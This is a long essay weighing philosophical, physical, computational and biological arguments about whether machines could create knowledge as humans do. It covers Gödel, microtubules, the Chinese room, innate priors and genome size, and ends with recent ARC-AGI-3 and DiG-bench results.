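Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to capture her own reasoning, mistakes included, and nobody can show that a person's reasoning is consistent. There is some evidence that it often isn't. Gottlob Frege spent years setting out axioms from which he meant to derive arithmetic. In 1902, when the second volume of this work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction. An inconsistent system proves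 everything, including its own G, so anyone who had looked at Frege's axioms a year earlier and "seen" that their G was true would have been wrong.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a framework for sorting objections to machine consciousness, describes Lucas and Penrose as relying on the ability of insightful people to intuit that many formal systems are consistent. It is reasonable to believe people can do this, but their argument requires a mathematician to recognise the consistency of the one system that matches her own mind, which would presumably be enormous and unlike anything she had studied.

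Penrose's later version tries to avoid this by starting from a mathematician's confidence that she is sound, meaning that what she proves is true. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of it. The mathematician supposes that the formal system F captures her reasoning. Since she knows that she is sound, she concludes that F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F. So she knows that the Gödel statement of F′ is true, although F′ can't prove it, which contradicts her supposition. She no longer has to inspect F, but she still has to know that she is sound. Frege would have said that he was sound too, and his axioms turned out to be inconsistent.

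In a passage quoted in *Paradigms for computation*, Penrose infers that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". A machine could fit that description, because its procedure might be slightly unsound, or might be sound without anyone being able to establish that it was.

One attempted repair, *Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (2024), lets an idealised mathematician make mistakes and withdraw them, and counts only the claims she eventually settles on. It still has to assume that these claims are sound and that she knows this about a precisely defined version of herself. Even then, its theorem gives only a choice between alternatives. Gödel reached a similar conclusion. He thought his own theorems showed that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. Koellner, who has traced the history,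 stresses that Gödel did not argue that the theorems rule out a mechanical mind.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) offers a more radical reply, arguing that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency if "consistency" is defined as the mathematician David Hilbert defined it. If so, machines never had the limitation that Lucas and Penrose attributed to them. Not every logician will accept the change of definition, but the simpler reply doesn't depend on it.

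Even if the argument were sound, it may not matter much here. A computer follows its program exactly, but the program can guess, contradict itself and revise, rather than assert only what it can prove. Alan Turing told an audience of mathematicians in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, argues that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers, and that copying people would require new kinds of computing. Some theorems do lie beyond a particular set of axioms. Goodstein's theorem, about sequences of whole numbers that grow enormously before falling to zero, doesn't follow from the usual axioms of arithmetic. Mathematicians proved it by using stronger axioms about infinite sets, and a program can use those axioms too. Deciding which new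 axioms to believe is harder and takes discernment, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that discernment is beyond computation.

### Quantum processes in microtubules

If Penrose is right that human insight is not computable, brains must do something that computers can't. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, developed a physical account of what that is.

1. Human mathematical insight is not computable.
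2. Computers can simulate every known physical process, so insight must depend on an unknown one. Penrose thinks it happens when gravity makes a quantum state collapse.
3. Quantum states in the brain's microtubules last long enough for this process to affect thought.
4. Computers don't use this process, so they can't have the insight.

Microtubules are hollow protein tubes that act as scaffolding inside cells. A quantum state can combine several possibilities at once, but contact with its surroundings destroys the combination. This is called decoherence, and it usually happens very fast in anything warm and wet. The proposal depends on the unknown process because familiar quantum effects would not put the brain beyond computation. An ordinary quantum computer can't compute anything that a conventional one couldn't compute eventually.

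Most of the argument has been about how long the quantum states last. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated that they would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the relevant events in the brain take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. His figure for microtubules was about 10⁻¹³ seconds, one ten-billionth of the time the fastest of those events takes.

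In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accepted Tegmark's result for whole neurons, as *Quantum Models of Mind* notes, but objected that his microtubule calculation concerned a kind of wave travelling along the tube, which their theory did not propose. After correcting that and some other values, they calculated that the quantum states would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They thought the states might last a hundredth or even a tenth of a second if the cell's internal gel also keeps the water around the tubes in an orderly arrangement. They suggested that energy from the cell's metabolism could help hold off decoherence, much as a laser keeps its light coherent at room temperature. *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010) adds that, under Tegmark's formula, the states last longer as the temperature rises, the opposite of what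 physicists observe.

These criticisms of Tegmark's formula are fair, but they help the theory less. The corrected figure is still at least ten times too short, and closing the rest of the gap would require conditions that nobody had shown to exist in a living neuron.

Two experiments from 2024 have encouraged supporters. Researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then an anaesthetic gas. The rats took about 69 seconds longer than usual to lose consciousness, which suggests that the gas works partly through microtubules. But a drug that stiffens a cell's scaffolding could affect the cell in many ordinary ways, so the result isn't evidence of a quantum effect. Separately, a team led by the physicist Philip Kurian found that microtubules fluoresce under ultraviolet light more efficiently than their separate building blocks do. The team attributes this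 to superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together as a single quantum system. Sceptics might not have expected this quantum effect in a warm protein structure. But neither experiment detected gravity collapsing a quantum state, or anything that a computer couldn't simulate.

Even if Penrose and Hameroff are right about everything, their theory describes a physical process in protein tubes, and engineers could try to build devices that use it. If they couldn't manufacture a substitute for the tubes, they might grow them. The theory is therefore an argument against digital computers, not machines in general.

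### Understanding, consciousness and know-how

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes the rulebook prescribes, and passes back answers that seem to come from a native speaker. He does what a computer does, without understanding the questions or his answers.

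1. A program works by manipulating symbols according to their shape.
2. Understanding requires a grasp of what the symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols by shape is never enough for a grasp of meaning.
4. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand. Philosophers have debated this for more than forty years, but the outcome hardly matters for producing knowledge, because Searle stipulates that the answers are good. If the people outside asked about unsolved problems in chemistry and the rulebook were good enough to answer them, the slips of paper would contain new chemistry. Other chemists could test it, and some of it would end up in textbooks.

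Searle called his position biological naturalism. He held that brains cause consciousness much as stomachs cause digestion, so a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated stomach would not digest a pizza. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a recent version in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). He argues that the brain's most basic job is to keep a living body's chemistry within safe limits, and that consciousness probably grows out of that. A computer has no living body to maintain, which Seth treats as a reason to think that conscious AI is unlikely on the present path. He carefully distinguishes consciousness from intelligence.

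People often miss that distinction when they borrow these arguments. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, the historian of science Matthew Cobb says of AI systems, "They do not understand anything," and adds that a maggot knows things about the outside world in a way that no computer does. The same article reports that neural networks can predict the structure of almost any known protein with high accuracy. Both statements could be true, because a system might make accurate predictions about proteins without understanding anything in Cobb's sense.

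To count as objections here, Searle's and Seth's arguments would need the added premise that only a conscious being can create knowledge. This is somewhat plausible, since mathematicians often report that an approach feels right before they can justify it, and perhaps the feeling helps them select ideas. But the objector would then have to show that no process without feeling could make the same selections. Searle's argument can't show this, because the man in his room gives all the right answers without understanding any of them.

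Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, did predict that machines would fail at tasks. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued roughly as follows.

1. Human intelligence rests on know-how that people acquire by having bodies and coping with situations.
2. Nobody can write this know-how down completely as facts and rules.
3. Computers can do only what somebody has written down as facts and rules.
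4. So computers can't have human intelligence.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, whose programmers did try to write everything down. But his premise about computers is no longer true, because nobody writes, or could write, the rules by which a neural network recognises a face. In the 1992 edition he accepted that his original objection did not apply to neural networks, and asked instead whether a network without a human body and human needs would ever generalise from its experience as people do.

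Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also argue, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, that practical know-how operates below the level of consciousness, so nobody could ever supply a machine with the data to learn it. But a machine with a body can collect its own data. In 2023 a racing drone from the University of Zurich beat three human champions after learning to fly by trial and error, mostly in simulation, with no human pilot to imitate.

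Dreyfus's argument still has some force against a system that only reads. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that nobody succeeded from published papers alone, and that the successful teams had all been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. So part of what a civilization knows is not in its records. To acquire that knowledge, an AI system would need to be able to do physical work, or have access to people who can.

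### Systems too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith hold that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence. Their main argument comes from the mathematics of modelling, and know-how is a side issue. They are strict materialists, so they don't think the brain contains anything supernatural.

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, a person in a changing environment.
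3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Their support for the third premise is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases together. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the failure of this with a gamble from the economist Ole Peters. In every round, a coin toss multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since

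$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

But a single player who gets as many good tosses as bad ones has her money multiplied, per round, by

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

If she starts with £100, she will typically have about 52 pence after a hundred rounds. The average over all possible players is more than £13,000, but a few very lucky ones account for nearly all of that.

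Machine learning has a related weakness. A program that does well on its training examples is guaranteed to do well on new cases only if they come from the same source. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a machine would have no guarantee of coping with new situations, but people don't have one either. They argue that nobody can model a non-ergodic world, yet they also say that the human brain responds adequately to such a world without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. So at least one physical system copes with novelty without an adequate model of everything it might meet, and a machine might too. Evolution also produced the brain without a mathematical model of it. The weak point in their argument is the assumption that engineers must describe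 intelligent behaviour in equations before a machine can show it, because the programmers of a learning system describe only how it should change in response to experience.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on word sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because most long sentences are new and chatbots routinely handle them. They presumably mean new kinds of situations, which is a more serious prediction but harder to test. They acknowledge that the flaws they find in popular AI tests weaken the case for machine intelligence but don't prove it impossible.

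### A proof that the learning problem is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant far more than the other critics. They assume for the sake of argument that thinking is computation and that a program with human abilities exists. They claim to have proved that engineers could not find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

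A problem is intractable, in their sense, if the time needed to solve it grows so steeply with its size that large cases are hopeless. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect samples of human behaviour as she likes. Each sample pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, present or future, and she has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that meets this standard:

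$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complicated the situations are. If 3 per cent of behaviours are human-like, a program that picks at random will be right 3 per cent of the time. A has to beat that by a small margin, ε, which may shrink as situations get more complicated, but not too quickly. She also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries. The conclusion is surprising because this bar is very low.

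1. To create human-like AI by learning, engineers need a fast method that finds such a program from samples of human behaviour.
2. Anyone with such a method could also solve a certain puzzle quickly.
3. The puzzle has no fast solution.
4. So engineers have no such method, and never will.

The puzzle is called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

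Van Rooij and colleagues feed the puzzle's samples to Dr Ingenia's method as if they were human behaviour. They test the program it returns on fresh samples, and repeat the process several times. A perfect program exists if and only if the best of the returned programs beats chance. This procedure would solve the puzzle quickly, so the method can't exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in that step. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's samples can come from almost any source that a computer can run quickly. A method might therefore learn a great deal from people but nothing from the puzzle. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no method can learn every pattern of this kind, which computer scientists already knew.

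Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof is specific to people. If it worked, it would also prove that no computer can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would even prove that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Real photographs have a structure that the right kind of network learns easily, and human behaviour has structure too. For example, chess players mostly make legal moves.

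A defender could say that human behaviour includes arbitrary patterns, because a person with a pencil and enough patience can carry out any procedure, including one that scrambles its input beyond recognition. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can carry out every procedure in their heads. If they work on paper, the procedure may be easier to learn when the data include their written steps. Without those steps, the task may be unnatural, like predicting encrypted messages without ever seeing the key.

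He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is easy to learn, and good methods for learning it might not exist. But an intractable problem can still have solvable cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is intractable in general, yet mathematicians found the exact shortest route through one set of 85,900 points in 2006. As *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, intractability results mostly concern fully general solutions as problems grow without limit.

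A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), adds a more general reason for suspicion. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk and reason, so anyone who thinks no physical process could do so in a feasible amount of time has to believe either that an astronomically unlikely event happened here or that the standard assumptions about hard problems are wrong. This doesn't directly refute van Rooij and colleagues, since evolution had no samples of human behaviour to imitate. But a system that builds its own science needn't imitate people either, so their theorem, even if repaired, would be about a different task.

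### The case that a machine could

These arguments fail, but that leaves open whether a machine could do what a brain does. People who believe this is possible need to give their own reasons, and the most general one comes from physics.

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A suitable computer could simulate any finite physical system as accurately as anyone liked.
3. An accurate simulation of a mathematician's brain would produce the theorems that the mathematician would have produced.
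4. So a computer could produce human knowledge.

The second premise comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every physical system of this kind. He meant a quantum computer, because ordinary computers can't simulate quantum systems perfectly, though they can approximate the same results much more slowly. Searle's remark that a simulated stomach can't digest a real pizza doesn't count against the third premise, because a proof found by a simulated mathematician is a real proof. A simulated chemist, however, would need a real laboratory.

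Landgrebe and Smith make three objections to this argument. They correctly point out that Deutsch's principle, the argument's main unproved assumption, is a conjecture about physics. If Penrose were right about gravity, the principle would be false. They also say that nobody could ever measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles in a brain. That is a good objection to making an exact copy of a particular person. But mathematicians can still prove theorems after a fever or a cup of coffee, either of which disturbs vast numbers of those particles, so whatever makes them good at mathematics must survive at a coarser level of detail, though nobody knows how coarse. Finally, they object that even an exact simulation would follow only one path of an unpredictable system. But a human life also follows only one such path, and some people still do a lot of mathematics.

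A thought experiment tries to reach the same conclusion without physics.

1. A device could replace one neuron, sending its neighbours the same signals that the neuron would have sent.
2. The rest of the brain would then carry on as before, and so would the person's speech and writing.
3. Surgeons could repeat the operation until no neurons were left.
4. The result would be a machine that wrote whatever the person would have written.

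Philosophers mostly use this story to argue about whether consciousness would fade during the operations, but for knowledge, it is enough that the writing stays the same. It is doubtful whether a device could stand in for a neuron. Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Slow-acting chemicals also spread through whole regions of the brain and change how it behaves. The neurobiologist Mac Shine says he would have no idea where to put these in an artificial network, while another neuroscientist, Srikanth Ramaswamy, expects that programmers can replace them with equivalent algorithms. Seth doubts that anyone could separate what a neuron does from how it keeps itself alive. The device would also have to change with experience as the neuron would have, or the patient would be able to talk but never learn anything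 new.

Researchers have begun using fruit flies to find out how much detail matters. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a version of it into a computer model in which every neuron followed the same simple rule of adding up its incoming signals and firing when the total passed a threshold. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and most of the predictions the team checked in living flies were correct. In 2025 another team released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls its legs and wings.

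It is striking that such a crude rule works at all, and this counts against the idea that a copy of a brain must include every molecule to do anything useful. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and the largest detailed maps of mammal brains cover only fragments, such as a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. More importantly, Shiu's model reproduces some of the fly's reflexes but can't learn, because its connections never change. It therefore doesn't yet test the ability that matters here.

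Deutsch doesn't think copying a brain is the way to succeed. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, so it can run whatever program makes a person creative. On this view, no ability of the human brain is permanently beyond every machine. The argument depends on his principle about physics and on the assumption that creativity is either fully present or entirely absent, which he finds compelling but hasn't proved. Like the wider claim that a machine could produce human knowledge, the argument sets no limit on the time or memory the machine might need.

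Yet Deutsch is scathing about existing programs. By creativity he means guessing new explanations and criticising them, and he thinks chatbots don't do this, however fluent they become. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether he would change his mind if a future model worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had done it, and Deutsch said he would. Until then, he expects more computing power to achieve little, because he thinks nobody can program an ability that nobody understands. But evolution produced creative brains without understanding anything, so engineers might also stumble on creativity before they have a theory of it.

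## What evolution built into the brain, and whether it can be copied

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to produce a creative brain. This suggests a subtler version of the magic-sauce objection, in which the special feature is inherited. Over that time, many ways of seeing, moving and learning arose, and the ones that worked ended up in human DNA. A baby therefore starts well ahead of a neural network with random weights, and people never really learned from scratch.

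An inherited starting design doesn't count as teaching, though, so it is a problem for a machine only if the machine can't have an equivalent. Researchers use the term "innate prior" for a built-in tendency to learn some things more easily than others. Whether a machine could have the human prior depends on what that prior contains and how large it is.

### What babies know before anyone teaches them

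The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies start life with core knowledge, a few separate systems for dealing with objects, people's actions, numbers and places. The object system treats things as solid and still there when out of sight. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back like a drawbridge towards a box. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped against it, as if the first event surprised them.

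Longer looking is an indirect sign of surprise. A five-month-old has also spent more than a thousand hours awake, which may be long enough to learn that boxes are solid. Newborns have had much less time to learn. In 2009 Véronique Izard and colleagues played strings of 4 or 12 syllables to babies about two days old, who then looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes. The babies showed no reliable preference when the numbers were 4 and 8. Chicks are better subjects than newborns because experimenters can control everything a chick has seen since it hatched. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara found that inexperienced chicks preferred to search for a missing object behind a screen big enough to hide it rather than one that was too small.

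The chicks are a problem for the objection, because if a chick knows that a large object can't hide behind a small screen, that knowledge can't be what enabled people to do chemistry. Spelke agrees that the core systems are old and that many animals share them. She thinks people got further because language lets them combine what the separate systems represent. If she is right, much of the human advantage depends on something children learn from others.

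The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes a broader case for inheritance in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Colts walk within hours of birth and newly hatched spiders can hunt, so he thinks most of what animals do comes from wiring that their genes lay down and learning later adjusts. In his view, AI researchers are wrong to compare training a network with raising a child, because much of the training corresponds to evolution. Zador wants engineers to build such wiring into AI systems too, and he doesn't argue that machines can't catch up.

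### A cortex that starts out ignorant

Byrnes defends nearly the opposite view of the human brain in his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He hypothesizes that about 96 per cent of the brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, produces useless output at first and improves only by learning within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, contains circuits that evolution wired for particular jobs. Some of these control breathing and flinching. Others supply innate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for other people's approval, which steer what the cortex learns. Byrnes calls the learning within a lifetime "learning from scratch" in something like the engineers' sense, so the cortex might still get most of its knowledge from parents and books.

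An experiment on ferrets gives the hypothesis some support. Mriganka Sur's laboratory rerouted the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to a part of the brain that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use them to detect light. This suggests that one general learning procedure can work on whatever input it gets. But the rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal visual cortex, so evolution may have adapted each region to its usual job.

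Byrnes can accept most of Zador's examples, because the brainstem and spinal cord could get a colt onto its feet. He can accept some of Spelke's as well, if circuits outside the cortex direct a newborn's gaze. Spontaneous waves of activity in the retina also give the visual system input to learn from before birth. The remaining dispute is whether the cortex itself contains any inherited concepts. Byrnes would have difficulty explaining how newborns matched syllables to shapes, unless some older part of the brain can do it.

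If Byrnes is right, a machine would need only a good learning algorithm and suitable drives, not inherited facts about objects or numbers. The drives matter because a child with a perfect cortex but no curiosity, or no interest in what other people know, would probably learn very little.

### How much a genome can hold

The limit that the genome's size puts on this inheritance is easy to work out. Each base pair is one of four letters and so carries two bits, and a human genome has about 3.1 billion of them:

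$$3.1\times10^{9}\times 2\ \text{bits} = 6.2\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 0.78\ \text{gigabytes}$$

An adult brain has something like 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. To record where one of them leads, among 86 billion neurons, takes about 36 bits. A complete list would need

$$10^{14}\times\log_2(8.6\times10^{10}) \approx 3.6\times10^{15}\ \text{bits} \approx 450{,}000\ \text{gigabytes}$$

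which is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording how strong each connection is. So the genome can't contain a wiring diagram. It can contain rules for growing one, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type", and everything else has to come from learning, chance or the regular features of the world a child grows up in. Zador calls this squeeze the genomic bottleneck. In 2024 he and his colleagues imitated it by compressing the weights of artificial networks by several orders of magnitude. When they expanded the compressed version into a new network, it could perform almost as well as a fully trained one before it had seen any data.

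The genetic information that specifies the brain must take up less than 0.78 gigabytes. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8 per cent of the human genome, which would be some 64 megabytes for the entire body, though other biologists think more of the genome matters. The part that separates people from chimpanzees is smaller still. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened on the human side. A compact list of the human changes would take under 30 megabytes. Insertions and duplicated stretches would add to it, but most of the changes probably do nothing.

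These figures limit the length of the inherited specification, not the complexity of the adult brain, and they leave out the egg cell, whose machinery has to read the DNA. A short specification can also be hard to find. Nobody could guess a 32-byte encryption key by trying every possibility, for example. Evolution's search was easier because a slightly better brain was already useful, whereas a nearly correct key is useless. But each test took an animal's lifetime. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all those animals' nervous systems performed very roughly 10⁴¹ operations, trillions of times more than any company has used to train a model.

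That may overstate how hard it is to find the design again, since engineers are trying to produce intelligence and evolution wasn't. It could also understate the difficulty. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have pointed out that even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks how often it does would live on a planet where it did, so our history is poor evidence of how hard the search usually is.

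### A scaled-up primate brain

If evolution had added a new kind of component to the human brain, anatomists might expect to find something odd in it. Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for it by counting cells. She developed a way to dissolve brain tissue into a liquid that leaves the cell nuclei intact, then counted the nuclei in small samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that four men's brains contained 86 billion neurons on average, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. This is roughly what they would expect in any primate brain enlarged to human size.

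Primate brains pack neurons unusually densely, but this is true of monkeys as well as people. Rodents' neurons get bigger and sparser as their brains grow, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh about 35 kilograms. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only about 5.6 billion. Herculano-Houzel concludes that people are clever because they have the most cortical neurons. Another team, using a different method, has since counted about 37 billion in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale. If that count is right, the number of cortical neurons can't be the whole explanation.

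Geneticists have found some features that only the human line has. *ARHGAP11B*, a partial copy of an older gene, makes the cells that produce neurons multiply more. Marmoset foetuses given this gene grew a larger and more folded cortex. Another duplicate gene, *SRGAP2C*, makes synapses mature more slowly and lets neurons form more of them. Mice that carry it learned to tell sensations apart better than ordinary mice. The activity of genes involved in building synapses also peaks later in humans, at around five years of age in the prefrontal cortex, compared with within the first year in chimpanzees and macaques. A long childhood gives the brain more time to learn what adults know.

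Nobody has shown that these genes explain human intelligence, and there are surely others to find. Still, an engineer would recognize all the differences I just listed as settings: the number of units, the number of connections, and how long the connections stay easy to change.

### How many words a child needs

A learner with a good inheritance should need less experience, and people clearly need less than language models do. A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by adolescence. Developers typically train current language models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Even one trillion is about ten thousand times as many words as the child hears.

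Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model they can on roughly as much language as a child might encounter, either 100 million words or 10 million. In the first contest, the winning models outscored some that had trained on trillions of words, mostly on tests of grammar and simple comprehension. The 2024 winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Entrants could still train a model on the same text many times, whereas children don't hear everything their parents say repeated that way, so in 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the text. Some entries still beat the previous year's best methods. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 contest, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

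So a network can learn most of English grammar from far fewer than a trillion words. However, BabyLM models can't converse or reason like a twelve-year-old, and their training text wasn't very childlike. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) points out that only 39 per cent of the first contest's text was language a child might plausibly meet, and the rest included Wikipedia.

Children take in far more data by seeing, hearing and touching things than they do from words, and this is the usual explanation for why they need fewer words than language models. But children who are blind from birth learn to talk without billions of extra words, so sight can't be the main reason. The genome can't be supplying the missing text either, because a trillion English words take up about 6,000 gigabytes, several thousand times the genome's capacity. Children's advantage must therefore be mostly a better way of learning,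 and it must be compact.

### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this kind of economy. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task shows little by itself, because a programmer can build the skill in or buy it with unlimited practice. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula is

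$$\text{intelligence} \sim \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

The numerator is larger when a task differs more from what the system has already met. The denominator adds up what the system knew about the task at the start and what it took in while learning. A chess program full of grandmasters' openings plays well but scores poorly, because those openings add to the denominator. In a sense, anything useful that a baby inherits through evolution lowers her score in the same way.

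To compare people and machines fairly on this definition, a test should rely only on priors that both have. Chollet's tests use Spelke's core knowledge. The latest, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), has 135 small video games on a grid of coloured squares. They involve objects, simple geometry, basic physics and things that pursue goals, but no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players have at most seven kinds of action and have to work out for themselves what these do, what the rules are and how to win.

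To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human takes by the number the machine takes and squares the result, so a machine that takes twice as many actions gets 25 per cent and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished, so the claim that people solve every game doesn't mean that a typical person could finish them all.

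### From half a per cent to a hundred

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation then made the human baseline less demanding, which raised the best score to 0.50 per cent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software used to connect it to the games, called a harness.

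ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and its private reasoning is lost between moves. The other harness uses OpenAI's system for managing the context window, which keeps the reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. The model's weights are the same in both cases.

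| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same treatment, but the other one seems fairer to me for comparing a model with a person.

The human players could keep their train of thought from one move to the next. On that harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

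Other companies' models soon followed. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores probably come from the providers' own context management, because the same table lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent.

People still cost far less. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they completed. The newer models may also have had relevant practice, since their developers trained them after the format became public. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 once used those puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning without being given it.

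A deeper problem with treating these scores as a measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense is that they count what a player does inside the game but not the knowledge the player brought to it. Astra kept track of the games in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented as it played, which it could hardly have done without having read a lot of algebra and computer code. The human testers had also been to school. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a machine trained on human writing can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people can, but it doesn't show whether a machine without that training could.

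### Games made of text

In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) object that ARC-AGI-3 does not separate discovery from visual perception. Their 70 games use short strings of characters, which suit a language model, but players again aren't told the rules or goals. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, Knaves tell the truth when Knights outnumber them. Many games have a sandbox where players can experiment without using up moves.

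At least one person beat each game on the first attempt. The best single model, Claude Opus 5, beat 50, and the models that played without extra software beat 57 between them. The combined figure is the better comparison because the human result also pools the successes of many players, mostly keen puzzle-solvers. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules, its wins rose from 18 to 69, so its main difficulty had been working out the rules. Gemini and people needed about the same number of steps on the levels that both completed.

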